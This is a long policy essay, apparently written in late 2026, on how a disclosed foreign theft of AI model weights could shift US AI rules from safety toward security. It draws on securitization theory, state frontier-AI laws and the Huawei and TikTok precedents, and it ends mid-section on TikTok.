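# How a publicized foreign theft of AI model weights could turn US AI policy toward national security

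## Stolen model weights and US AI policy at the end of 2026

Model weights are the billions of numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to answer users' questions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. American companies own the weights of the world's most capable models. Throughout 2026, former intelligence officials and policy researchers warned Congress that foreign states, especially China, want to steal American AI.

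If a foreign state stole model weights and the public found out, scholars might call the disclosure an espionage shock. The United States has only begun to write rules for advanced AI, and most of those rules aim to stop AI systems from causing harm. After such a disclosure, lawmakers and officials might abandon that aim in favor of keeping the technology out of foreign hands, pursue both aims, or hold some hearings and move on. Each course would shift influence among companies, agencies and advocates. Nobody has yet observed the effects of such a disclosure, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from theory, older spying cases, surveys, and Washington's response to less serious losses.

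### What a thief would get

California's AI safety law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs." The research organization RAND describes weights as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A developer uses money, chips and months of work to produce them, and a thief who copies the file needs none of these. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, block dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Whoever holds that copy can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

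A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a forum post that its author calls hastily written, argues that a state such as Russia could not normally make money by selling access to one, because it lacks the computing infrastructure to compete with OpenAI on price. But an intelligence service that wants the model for its own hackers needs far fewer chips than a company with millions of customers, so a chip shortage does more to protect the owner's market than to prevent the model's use in espionage.

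Lohn (2026) writes in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, that China has more reason than before to steal from AI companies. The leading models now give their users an edge in hacking. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release, so a foreign government would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. The AI companies also hold lists of thousands of newly found software flaws, which would be worth stealing too. Still, Lohn calls the incentives mixed. He says China competes mainly by getting its models widely used, and it does this by giving away models that are cheap to build and good enough for many purposes. He adds that China blocks American AI services within the country.

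Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is often legitimate, as the law and policy site Just Security notes, and outsiders find it hard to measure how much ability any one campaign transfers. It became a public grievance in 2026, when *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models. The law on distillation is unsettled, and Lohn doubts that the main hacking, copyright and economic espionage statutes clearly forbid it. There is much less legal doubt about breaking into a company's servers to copy a file of weights.

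Unlike stolen weights, stolen documents and source code only show a rival how to build a model. The rival still needs data, chips, engineers and a long training run. Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’* reports that a former CIA officer told senators a Google engineer had stolen AI secrets for China and used them to build a company. That theft was serious, but the engineer did not take a finished model.

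### Many warnings, no confirmed theft

As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time. The known incidents fall short of that. In October, intruders took datasets and billing records from Fireworks, which supplies AI infrastructure to other businesses. The company blamed criminals (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Also in October, an OpenAI engineer was arrested and accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI employee arrested*).

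The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI said that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to critical AI secrets, including weights. Nobody has published proof, but companies do keep breaches quiet. When a hacker got into an OpenAI staff forum in 2023, the company told its employees and board but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to have no ties to a government (ITPro, *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, 2024). A secret theft may have large effects, but it cannot move public opinion or win votes in Congress until it is disclosed.

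The companies are spending on security as if the threat were real. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, according to a summary of Financial Times reporting (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors about job applicants who use false identities.

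Outside experts told Congress much the same. In April Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that China is short of capital, talent and chips and so must increasingly compete by illegitimate means. Magnier's *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (2026) reports that witnesses at a June hearing said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, but it also records cautions against broad anti-China measures. The House Intelligence Committee took up the subject in July. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, as saying that a Chinese spy agency today would be looking at "frontier model companies." H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had fallen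 far behind. The White House has told its security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence program like the one it ordered for quantum research.

Most of these witnesses come from security backgrounds, and their testimony is better evidence of how that community sees the danger than of how likely a theft is. But it does mean that if a theft became public, some people in Washington would already have an explanation and a list of remedies.

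### The rules already in place

Safety regulation means rules intended to stop AI systems from causing harm, such as requirements for testing, published safety plans, incident reports and audits. US states have written most of the country's rules. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. Developers must report critical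 safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same template with a 72-hour deadline and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The third state law, Illinois's SB 315, was signed on July 6, 2026, and closely tracks the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year, an addition that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out.

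These laws barely address the theft of a model. California and New York require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. But under both statutes, unauthorized access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could secretly copy a model without immediately injuring anyone, and the company would then have no duty under that clause to tell the state. New York's earlier bill text also counted weight theft as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) narrowed this to California's wording. Even a reported theft would stay out of public view, since both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymized summaries. The public would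 more likely learn of a theft from federal officials, a leak or the company itself.

Congress has passed no general safety statute for frontier AI. The federal government instead has an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order directed agencies to build a framework for evaluating the hacking abilities of advanced AI, and to widen access to frontier models for government and operators of critical infrastructure, according to NewKerala's *AI cyber risks, China concerns dominate US hearing* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that the framework was to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes the resulting framework as voluntary. Companies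 may submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, for review under agreed security terms. The framework places no limits on open models after release, and the White House does not plan to publish it. Federal policy therefore already leans toward security, since its only scheme for examining models before release grew out of worry about cyberattacks and is kept from the public.

The other three kinds of policy in question all treat AI as something to guard or to build up:

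- Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The familiar example is the restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which the administration loosened in late 2025. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used export controls against AI models themselves.
- Classification places information under state secrecy, so that only people with a clearance may see it. Arnold wants it for the riskiest models: the models and the methods for building them would become state secrets, and staff would need federal vetting. He would leave low-risk models alone.
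- Industrial policy is state support or direction of an industry through money, contracts, land, energy or ownership. A government guarantee for the financing of data centers would be one case. Lohn urges Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before they receive help of this sort, which would make security a condition of the subsidy.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, after a campaign in which candidates of both parties talked about job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer (2026) considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature, or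 two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

### Three possible results

Under displacement, security measures replace safety rules. The clearest sign would be a federal law that overrides the California, New York and Illinois statutes and substitutes duties to guard weights, with nothing on testing, publication or audits. Displacement could also take a form that is easy to miss. California and New York both let developers redact parts of their published safety documents to protect national security. If those documents shrank to little more than redaction notices in the year after a theft, security would have displaced the safety rules without any legislature repealing them. Congress has no safety statute to displace, so the evidence there would be safety provisions in bills that had sponsors and votes before the disclosure and lost them afterward, while security provisions passed. Most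 bills die anyway, so this evidence would always be open to argument.

Addition means that new security measures join existing safety rules, which stay in force. Developers would probably face binding new duties, such as mandatory protection of weights or vetting of staff, while still publishing risk assessments and reporting incidents. One check is whether the Illinois audits, due to begin in 2028, take place (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A federal takeover of incident reporting would not by itself count as displacement, because California and New York can both accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict as their own. Tougher protection of weights would not distinguish addition from displacement either, because the state laws already treat it as part of safety. The deciding duties are those that cover what a model might do in anyone's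 hands, including its owner's, such as help to build a weapon or escape control. If those duties remain and are actually enforced, the result is addition.

The third possibility is no lasting change. A theft could lead to hearings, angry statements and many bills, yet two years later the statutes, budgets and rules could look much as they would have without it. This would be hard to judge because policy was already changing before any theft. The warnings, the June order and the distillation advisory had already been issued, and the new Congress may pass a safety law because of concerns about jobs or children. Someone who only compared policy before and after a theft could credit the theft with controls that were already coming, or could see a safety law that the midterms had made likely and conclude that the theft did safety no harm. Better evidence of a theft's effect would be a statute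 that cites the theft in its findings, or yes votes from members who had opposed the same measure a few months earlier.

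## How securitization theory explains a shift in policy

In international relations, securitization is the process by which an ordinary policy question becomes a matter of survival. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gave the idea its standard form and is the main text of the Copenhagen School. The theory is useful here because it treats a policy change as something people have to bring about, not an automatic result of an event. Even a serious theft of model weights could leave policy unchanged if nobody with authority presents it as a threat to survival, or if the people whose agreement is needed don't believe it.

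### Speakers, audiences and routines

In securitization theory, a securitizing actor, usually a political leader or senior official, claims that something faces a threat to its existence. The threatened thing is called the referent object and is most often the state or the nation. The actor then asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that normal rules would forbid or delay. This is a securitizing move, and it becomes securitization if the audience accepts the claim, whether or not the threat is real. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) quotes the 1998 book's test for securitization, which is whether the argument leads an audience to tolerate "violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed."

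The 1998 book places public issues on a spectrum that runs from matters the state ignores, through ordinary public policy, to matters that governments handle fast and outside the usual rules. American AI safety rules were in the middle in 2026, since legislatures voted on them and companies lobbied over them. Desecuritization is the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics, and Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred it in the long run.

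They also named three conditions that help a move succeed. The speaker should follow the familiar form of a security argument, with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker should also hold a position of authority. Finally, the threat should resemble things that people already fear, such as tanks on a border. A theft by Chinese spies easily meets this last condition, because Americans have decades of spy stories to compare it with. The escape of an AI system from human control has no such precedent outside fiction. This alone is some reason to expect security arguments to gain more support than safety arguments after a theft.

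The book contains little about the audience beyond defining it as "those the securitizing act attempts to convince." Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, tried to fill this gap in a 2005 article, *The Three Faces of Securitization*. He argued that speakers succeed by fitting their language to the audience's experience and to current circumstances. He also distinguished moral support, which comes from the public and other groups whose goodwill a leader wants, from formal support, which comes from the institution with the power to authorize a measure. The two can diverge, since a legislature may pass a measure that voters dislike or fail to pass one they support. In such cases, Balzacq thought, a government needs formal support in order to act.

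Wertman and Kaunert (2023) similarly distinguish between formal and political audiences. A state's rules create the formal audience, while a political audience matters because the speaker, or the audience itself, believes it does. A president may not legally need AI companies' approval for an export rule, but may seek it anyway, believing the rule will fail without their help.

Other scholars doubt that speeches matter so much. Croft, in *European non-traditional security theory*, names Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans as the promoters of "insecuritization theory," which many scholars call the Paris School. In their account, security grows through the daily work of professionals, such as police analysts building databases, border officers sorting travelers, and vetting offices widening their checks. This can happen without a leader declaring an emergency or an audience accepting one. Much of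 what happened to American AI in 2026 fits this description, including the labs' recruitment of former intelligence staff and the unpublished federal scheme for reviewing models. A later review that Balzacq co-wrote found that securitization research had moved well beyond the speech act and now gave much more weight to practices and processes.

### The precedent of cyber security

Cyber security is the closest parallel to stolen weights, and the founders of securitization theory misjudged it. Their 1998 book cited the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as a mere attempt at securitization, with "no cascading effects on other security issues." A decade later, Hansen and Nissenbaum concluded that the attempt had succeeded. They pointed to a presidential commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, the subject's prominent place in the Department of Homeland Security, a national strategy in 2003,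 and a NATO-backed center in Estonia in 2008.

They found that three patterns of argument stand out in this field. In hypersecuritization, speakers describe a chain of disasters in which a damaged network brings down banks, power and the military almost at once, although nothing of that size has happened. Speakers also tie the danger to everyday experiences, such as having a credit card number stolen, that help people imagine the looting of a bank. In technification, speakers present the issue as one for technical experts, which makes a political choice look neutral.

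A president could use all three after a theft of weights, but the appeal to everyday life would be the weakest because the theft wouldn't change anyone's bank balance. Technification would be easy because only a few engineers and intelligence analysts could tell whether the thief had a complete copy and what it could do, and most of them would work for the company or the government.

Hansen and Nissenbaum tested their ideas on the 2007 cyberattacks against Estonia. That April and May, after the government decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic and brought down those of the president, the parliament, news media and the two largest banks. The defense minister spoke of a national security situation, and other officials blamed Russia. The *New York Times* called the episode the first real war in cyberspace. But Estonia could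 not persuade its NATO allies that the alliance's mutual defense clause applied. Nobody produced accepted evidence that the Russian state was responsible. The attackers had not damaged the systems that run electricity or transport, and one British newspaper remarked that no one had died.

NATO did send experts, and within about a year it had adopted a cyber defense policy and backed the new center in Tallinn. Estonia's securitizing move therefore achieved several of its smaller demands but not its largest. A theft of weights seems most likely to follow the same pattern, since it would be just as hard to attribute in public and might do no visible damage for months.

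### The nation or humanity

Unlike most security arguments, many warnings about AI concern everyone. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) used the term macrosecuritization for moves above the level of the state, including those that make all humanity the referent object. Securitization theory had mostly dealt with states and similar groups, which can easily portray one another as threats. Speakers have trouble finding an audience for claims about dangers to the whole international system. A researcher who says that AI could cause human extinction, and who asks governments to suspend normal competition because of it, is attempting macrosecuritization.

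Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why such attempts usually fail. His 2023 dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, examines efforts to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. No world authority can act for humanity, so the great powers decide. They may agree on joint measures when their leaders mainly fear the danger, but each puts its own power first when they mainly fear each other. Sears attributes the outcome to how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence rival domestic advocates have over decision-makers, and what leaders believe about the threat.

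All three of Sears's variables would favor the national framing after a theft, though he did not study one. A rival that obtained a frontier model would upset the distribution of power. Intelligence agencies would gain influence at the expense of scientists who want cooperation. And a president who had just learned that China stole from an American company would probably see China, rather than the model, as the danger.

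This evidence is limited because there are only three main cases, the AI case is unfinished, and the treaty on biological weapons is at least a partial success for the humanity framing. Sears also counts a case as a failure when states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger, so the bad outcome is part of the definition, and separate evidence is needed to show that the national framing caused it. The most important limit for American law is that Sears explains relations among great powers. California could keep requiring safety plans while the federal government raced China. The two framings can also support each other. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) suggests that, with nuclear weapons, a state that neglects humanity's survival also undermines its own.

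Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a different objection to Sears, responding to his 2020 proposal for a security policy with humanity as its referent object. They argue that the language of security developed around sovereign states that claim a right to suspend normal rules, and that it may keep that character when applied to the planet. Somebody has to decide who speaks for humanity, and they fear it will be a "global security elite" working within existing hierarchies. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and near, from risks, which concern conditions that might lead to harm later. Emergency measures against risks could spread with no natural end.

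This doesn't contradict Sears's history, but it weakens a hope that some safety advocates may draw from it. Someone who responds to a theft by saying that the stolen model endangers all humanity might get centralized control and secrecy instead of published safety plans and outside audits. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses a similar distinction to sort American texts about AI. In its scheme, language about threats justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, while language about risks justifies precautions and safety margins. On that view, whether a speaker describes a threat or a risk may matter as much as whom it endangers.

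### Focusing events, windows and ratchets

Scholars of public policy explain sudden policy changes without relying on claims that survival is at stake. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events" such as earthquakes and oil spills. These events are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. They move a problem up the policy agenda, but whether policy changes depends a good deal on whether organized groups are ready to use the opportunity.

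A theft of weights fits all but the last part of that definition, because the company and the FBI would probably know weeks or months before the public did. Unless the news leaked, officials would have time to choose when to announce it, settle on an explanation and draft remedies, which nobody can do before an earthquake.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that develop more or less separately: problems that get attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the streams meet. Advocates then attach proposals they already have to the problem getting attention, and they must do so quickly, before the window closes.

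In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew in each major war and depression of the twentieth century and shrank afterward, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. He compared this to a ratchet. Emergency agencies find new work, courts leave precedents in place, and citizens get used to powers they once thought improper.

These accounts agree with securitization theory that attention would jump after a disclosure, but they differ on what would follow. If securitization succeeds, governments adopt exceptional measures, often in secret and under executive authority. In Kingdon's account, Congress is more likely to pass an ordinary law made from old proposals, which now include safety rules as well as controls. For example, a member of Congress could take the Illinois audit requirement, add a duty to protect weights, and propose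 both as a response to the theft. Security measures are therefore more likely to be added to safety rules if the theft opens a policy window than if the government treats it as an emergency.

The Copenhagen School and Kingdon also disagree about how much official language matters. If two thefts did equal damage, but officials described one as an attack on the nation and the other as corporate negligence, the Copenhagen School would expect the different descriptions to lead to different policies. Kingdon would look first at which proposals were ready and who held power.

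The 1998 book sets no time limit on an emergency; an issue stays securitized until people treat it as ordinary politics again. Kingdon would expect attention to fade much sooner. Higgs would agree that attention fades but warn that the powers remain, so a government could stop talking about stolen weights while a new vetting office kept screening AI researchers.

### A president announces a theft

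Imagine that in March 2027 the president says on television that Chinese intelligence has copied the weights of the most capable American model. He says the copy could disable power grids and banks and that the country has only months to respond. He announces tighter export controls on AI models and says the best models should become state secrets. He also asks Congress for money to build secure data centers and for a law that overrides state AI rules.

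The president has as much authority to speak about security as anyone in the country, but he may not speak first. If a newspaper breaks the story, the public may already think the company was careless, and the president must argue against that impression. The company is what the 1998 book calls a functional actor, one that affects the outcome without being the referent object or making the claim on its behalf. It knows best what the thief took, but it has a motive to understate the loss if it fears lawsuits and to overstate it if it hopes for federal protection and contracts.

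The policy response depends partly on what the president says is in danger. If the president says the nation is about to lose its lead in AI, controls and secrecy follow naturally. If the president warns that someone could use the stolen model to make a weapon and kill ordinary Americans, listeners may ask why the company built a model that can help with weapons, and who tested it. Those questions lead back to safety regulation. If the president describes the weights as stolen property, the response is mainly prosecution.

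Each of the four requests also has its own audience.

| Measure | Who must formally agree | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on models | The Commerce Department, and courts if a company sues | Companies warn that foreign customers will turn to other suppliers |
| Classification of models and methods | The executive branch for information that the government owns or controls; probably Congress for a company's own research | Researchers refuse to work under clearances, or a court rejects secrecy over private work |
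| Money for secure data centers | Congress | Voters already blame data centers for their utility bills |
| A law overriding state AI rules | Congress | Democrats and state governments defend the existing laws |

The president could get his export controls within days even if half the public disbelieved him, because his own appointees make the formal decision. The override of state laws needs Congress, so it could fail even if nearly everyone believed him. The Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms and would control Congress by March 2027. They could agree that the threat is real and still reject the override. Displacement by statute is therefore hard, much harder than displacement by neglect. For example, a company could redact more of its safety documents after the speech without first persuading Congress or the public.

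The securitizing move could also fail for lack of public evidence. Beijing would deny the theft, and American agencies would hesitate to publish proof that exposed their sources. Estonia's largest demand failed over the same problem. Weeks might then pass without a power grid failing, and warnings that only months remained to act would begin to look exaggerated.

Opponents would respond in the meantime. The scholarly blog Duck of Minerva criticizes the original theory for leaving out rival coalitions that answer a securitizing move with their own appeals, as well as the journalists and intellectuals who question it. In this case, a rival coalition could accept every fact in the president's speech and use those facts to make a strong case for regulation, arguing that a company that cannot guard its model should not build the next one without outside inspectors. The president might also never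 give the speech, if he wanted a trade deal with Beijing more than a confrontation.

If the move succeeded, the issue could later stop being treated as an emergency in several ways. Washington and Beijing might reach an agreement, another crisis might dominate the news, or Congress might replace temporary orders with a normal statute. Officials might also hand the matter to a technical agency that writes security standards for AI companies. Hansen and Nissenbaum would hesitate to call this handoff desecuritization, because the public would have no more say over the standards than it had over the emergency orders.

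### Predictions before the fact

A common-sense complaint about the theory is that it can explain any outcome afterward but can't predict one. An analyst can attribute a successful move to an audience that accepted it and a failed move to a missing condition. Stritzel (2007) makes a related criticism, finding vague concepts and internal tensions in the theory's core, including its conditions for success. The Copenhagen School's own record supports him. Its founders considered the Pentagon's warnings about hackers marginal while the campaign was under way, and within a decade that judgment proved wrong.

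The complaint is largely right. Nobody has worked out how much each condition weighs, so the theory cannot give the probability that a particular speech will succeed. Hobson and Corry point out that Wæver offered it as a simplified model of how security language worked in its time. It can still yield conditional predictions, provided that the analyst names the audience and the measure before looking at the result. American law helps with this, because it settles who must approve most measures. Past spying scandals, official language, opinion surveys and Washington's response to distillation can test the following predictions, some of which come from the rival accounts:

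1. Governments go further when they can name the thief and show evidence. If vague accusations have moved policy as far as proven ones, Estonia is a poor guide.
2. Measures that the executive can take alone come first and go furthest, while measures that need Congress come later, in weaker form or never. A fast bipartisan statute would count against this.
3. Public alarm changes little without a formal decision, and a formal decision can do without public alarm. Polls should therefore be poor predictors of new controls.
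4. Officials who describe a danger to the nation ask for controls and secrecy, and those who describe harm from the model itself ask for testing and reporting. If both groups ask for the same things, the choice of referent object matters less than the Copenhagen School supposes.
5. Leaders who see AI as a contest between nations give up joint safety measures with the rival before they give up safety rules at home. Sears's argument bears directly on the joint measures and only loosely on the domestic rules.
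6. Most remedies adopted after a disclosure were in circulation before it. This is Kingdon's prediction, and a run of measures invented for the occasion would favor the Copenhagen account.
7. Attention fades within a year or two, but new offices, vetting rules and legal powers remain. Higgs would be wrong about this field if most of the powers lapsed along with the headlines.
8. Security measures spread even in years without a scandal, as the Paris School would expect. In that case a theft would only speed up a trend already under way. A flat record that jumps only after major disclosures would favor the accounts built on speeches and events.

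## Case histories: Huawei and TikTok

Huawei and TikTok are two well-documented cases in which the US government treated a Chinese technology as a national security threat. Huawei makes equipment for mobile phone networks. TikTok is a video app with about 170 million American users, and the Chinese company ByteDance controlled it in the United States until January 2026. Officials accused both of exposing Americans to Chinese spying and won strong measures against each, though they published little proof. This weakens the case for concluding from Estonia that governments need public evidence before they can go far.

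### Huawei from 2012 to 2018

American politicians had stopped a Chinese company on similar grounds before. In 2005 the state oil company CNOOC offered about $18.5 billion for Unocal, a California oil producer. Members of the American elite called for presidential action in the name of national security (Nyman, *'Red Storm Ahead'*, 2014). The House passed a resolution of concern by 398 votes to 15, and CNOOC withdrew before any agency ruled on the deal. Andrew Campion studied the bid in a doctoral thesis, *Constructing the China Threat* (2014), and later connected it to the telecom case in *From CNOOC to Huawei* (2020).

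*美国对华关系安全化评析* (Ding 丁, 2023), a Chinese-language critique of American policy, cites Campion's article for the view that an anti-China consensus among American elites directly drives the securitization of relations with Beijing. Ding blames Washington for nearly everything, so the critique deserves some skepticism. But if the claim about elites is right, the effect of a spying disclosure would depend heavily on attitudes toward China in Washington at the time. The years after 2012 fit that pattern fairly well.

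In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee published a bipartisan report on Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese maker of network equipment. The committee advised government agencies and their contractors to keep both companies' equipment out of sensitive systems, and it urged private carriers to find other suppliers. Some of the material was in a classified annex. The public part relied heavily on the companies' failure to answer questions about their finances, their management and their ties to the Communist Party, so they in effect had to prove their innocence. *China Cyber Threat* (Scissors and Bucci 2012), a sympathetic response written for the conservative Heritage Foundation two weeks later, advised Congress to consider the recommendations but not to use the report as an excuse for protectionism.

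Little happened for nearly six years. A 2013 spending law required a few agencies to review their purchases of Chinese-made computer systems, but it didn't cover private networks. Small rural carriers kept buying Huawei equipment "because it was affordable and it worked," according to a November 2026 report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee. The report compares Chinese AI models to Huawei.

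Friis and Lysne (2021), in *Huawei, 5G and Security*, apply securitization theory to the case and offer two reasons why the same accusation failed in 2012 and succeeded later. First, US policy toward China changed. In 2012 the United States was still trying to draw China into the existing order through trade and dialogue, an effort the Trump administration abandoned. Second, the technology changed. Engineers designed 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, to replace the separate networks that now carry phone calls, broadcasts, emergency services and military traffic, and to control machines remotely with delays of a few milliseconds. An enemy who could switch off a 5G network would therefore do far more harm than one who could switch off its predecessor. Friis and Lysne add that securitization would have failed if a simple technical check could have answered the worry, but inspecting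 the software was unlikely to do so. Their explanation does not involve any newly exposed spying operation.

Congress's first big measure came out of a dispute over ZTE. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to ZTE for seven years because the company had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and soon stopped its main operations. Trump then intervened on its behalf during trade talks with Beijing, and the department lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million in escrow and new management. The Senate had voted to restore the ban through the annual defense bill, but negotiators dropped that provision and kept a milder one, section 889, which Trump signed into law in August.

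Section 889 barred the government from buying equipment made by five Chinese companies and from doing business with contractors that used it. The companies were Huawei, ZTE, Dahua, Hytera and Hikvision (Reale, 2020, *Keeping Close Watch*). The 2012 committee had recommended much the same restrictions. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, and a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020.

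### The orders of 2019 and 2020

The administration's own measures went further than the 2018 law. On May 15, 2019, Trump declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of communications technology. His executive order let the Commerce Department block purchases of technology from companies under an adversary's control, though it did not name Huawei or China. The same day, the department announced that it would put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that American companies may not supply without a license.

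The administration cited an indictment accusing Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran as its reason for the listing. Prosecutors had also charged the company with stealing trade secrets. Friis and Lysne point out that these charges had nothing to do with the security of 5G. So the administration justified its most damaging measure with an offense that prosecutors could present in court, while the accusation of spying through the network remained largely private.

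The listing left a large gap because it covered only American goods and foreign goods with a substantial share of American content, while Huawei designed many of its best chips itself and had them made in Taiwan. In May 2020 the Commerce Department rewrote its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to things made abroad with American technology. A foreign factory that used American tools or software now needed a license to make chips to Huawei's designs, and advanced chip factories everywhere relied on American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips designed by others, so in August the department widened the rule to cover those too. It also added 38 Huawei affiliates in 21 countries to the Entity List, which Ding cites as a sign of how far the campaign had spread. The department made both rule changes without a vote in Congress, and Huawei's revenue fell by nearly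 29 percent in 2021.

The campaign was less successful abroad. Mark Esper, the defense secretary, warned allies in 2020 that choosing Huawei could endanger intelligence sharing with the United States. Friis and Lysne find that European governments mostly rejected the American view of China as a general threat but tightened 5G security. In January 2020, Britain gave Huawei a limited role in its 5G network despite the American campaign. In July, it ordered carriers to remove the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027 because the new American chip rule had made Huawei's future supplies unreliable. Tang (2020), in *Huawei Versus the United States*, interprets the conflict more as a contest over internet infrastructure outside national borders than as a trade dispute, and the British reversal fits that interpretation.

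### Removing the equipment

Carriers that stopped buying Huawei equipment still had the equipment they had already installed. A law that Trump signed in March 2020 set up a program to pay smaller carriers to remove, replace and destroy it, which the industry calls "rip and replace." Congress later appropriated $1.9 billion for the program. The Federal Communications Commission's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion, so the appropriation covered about 38 percent of them.

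The missing $3.08 billion delayed the work for years. Carriers received reduced payments and kept asking for more time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the rest from the Treasury, and in spring 2025 the agency raised the smaller carriers' allocations to their full estimates. Most of these carriers had until May 8, 2026, to finish. By mid-June they had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, and the FCC had approved about $1.5 billion in claims. It had also extended the deadlines for many of the other projects because of delays beyond the carriers' control. Level 3, a larger company, got less than 30 percent of its estimated costs and has until May 2027.

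Almost fourteen years after the committee's warning, some of the equipment was still in use. Nobody in Congress seriously defended keeping it, but removal was delayed because members found it easier to vote for than to fund. A law that orders AI developers to guard their weights against foreign intelligence services could face similar delays if it promises public money. The largest developers could pay for much of the security themselves, but universities and small firms that hold capable models would be in roughly the same position as the rural phone companies, which could not pay for the removal on their own.

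### TikTok and the courts

TikTok first worried officials in 2018, when ByteDance relaunched it in the United States after buying another video app, Musical.ly. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in the case (D.C. Circuit, 2024), an interagency committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies sent ByteDance a list of questions in 2019. On August 1, 2020, the committee concluded that TikTok could not do enough to reduce the risk and referred the matter to the president.

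Trump issued two orders within two weeks. The first relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. It led the Commerce Department to publish a list of banned dealings with ByteDance. The second told ByteDance to sell whatever supported TikTok's American operations. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the bans that autumn because they exceeded the president's authority under the act, which exempts personal communications and "informational materials." The judges didn't have to decide whether China was spying, and the bans never took effect.

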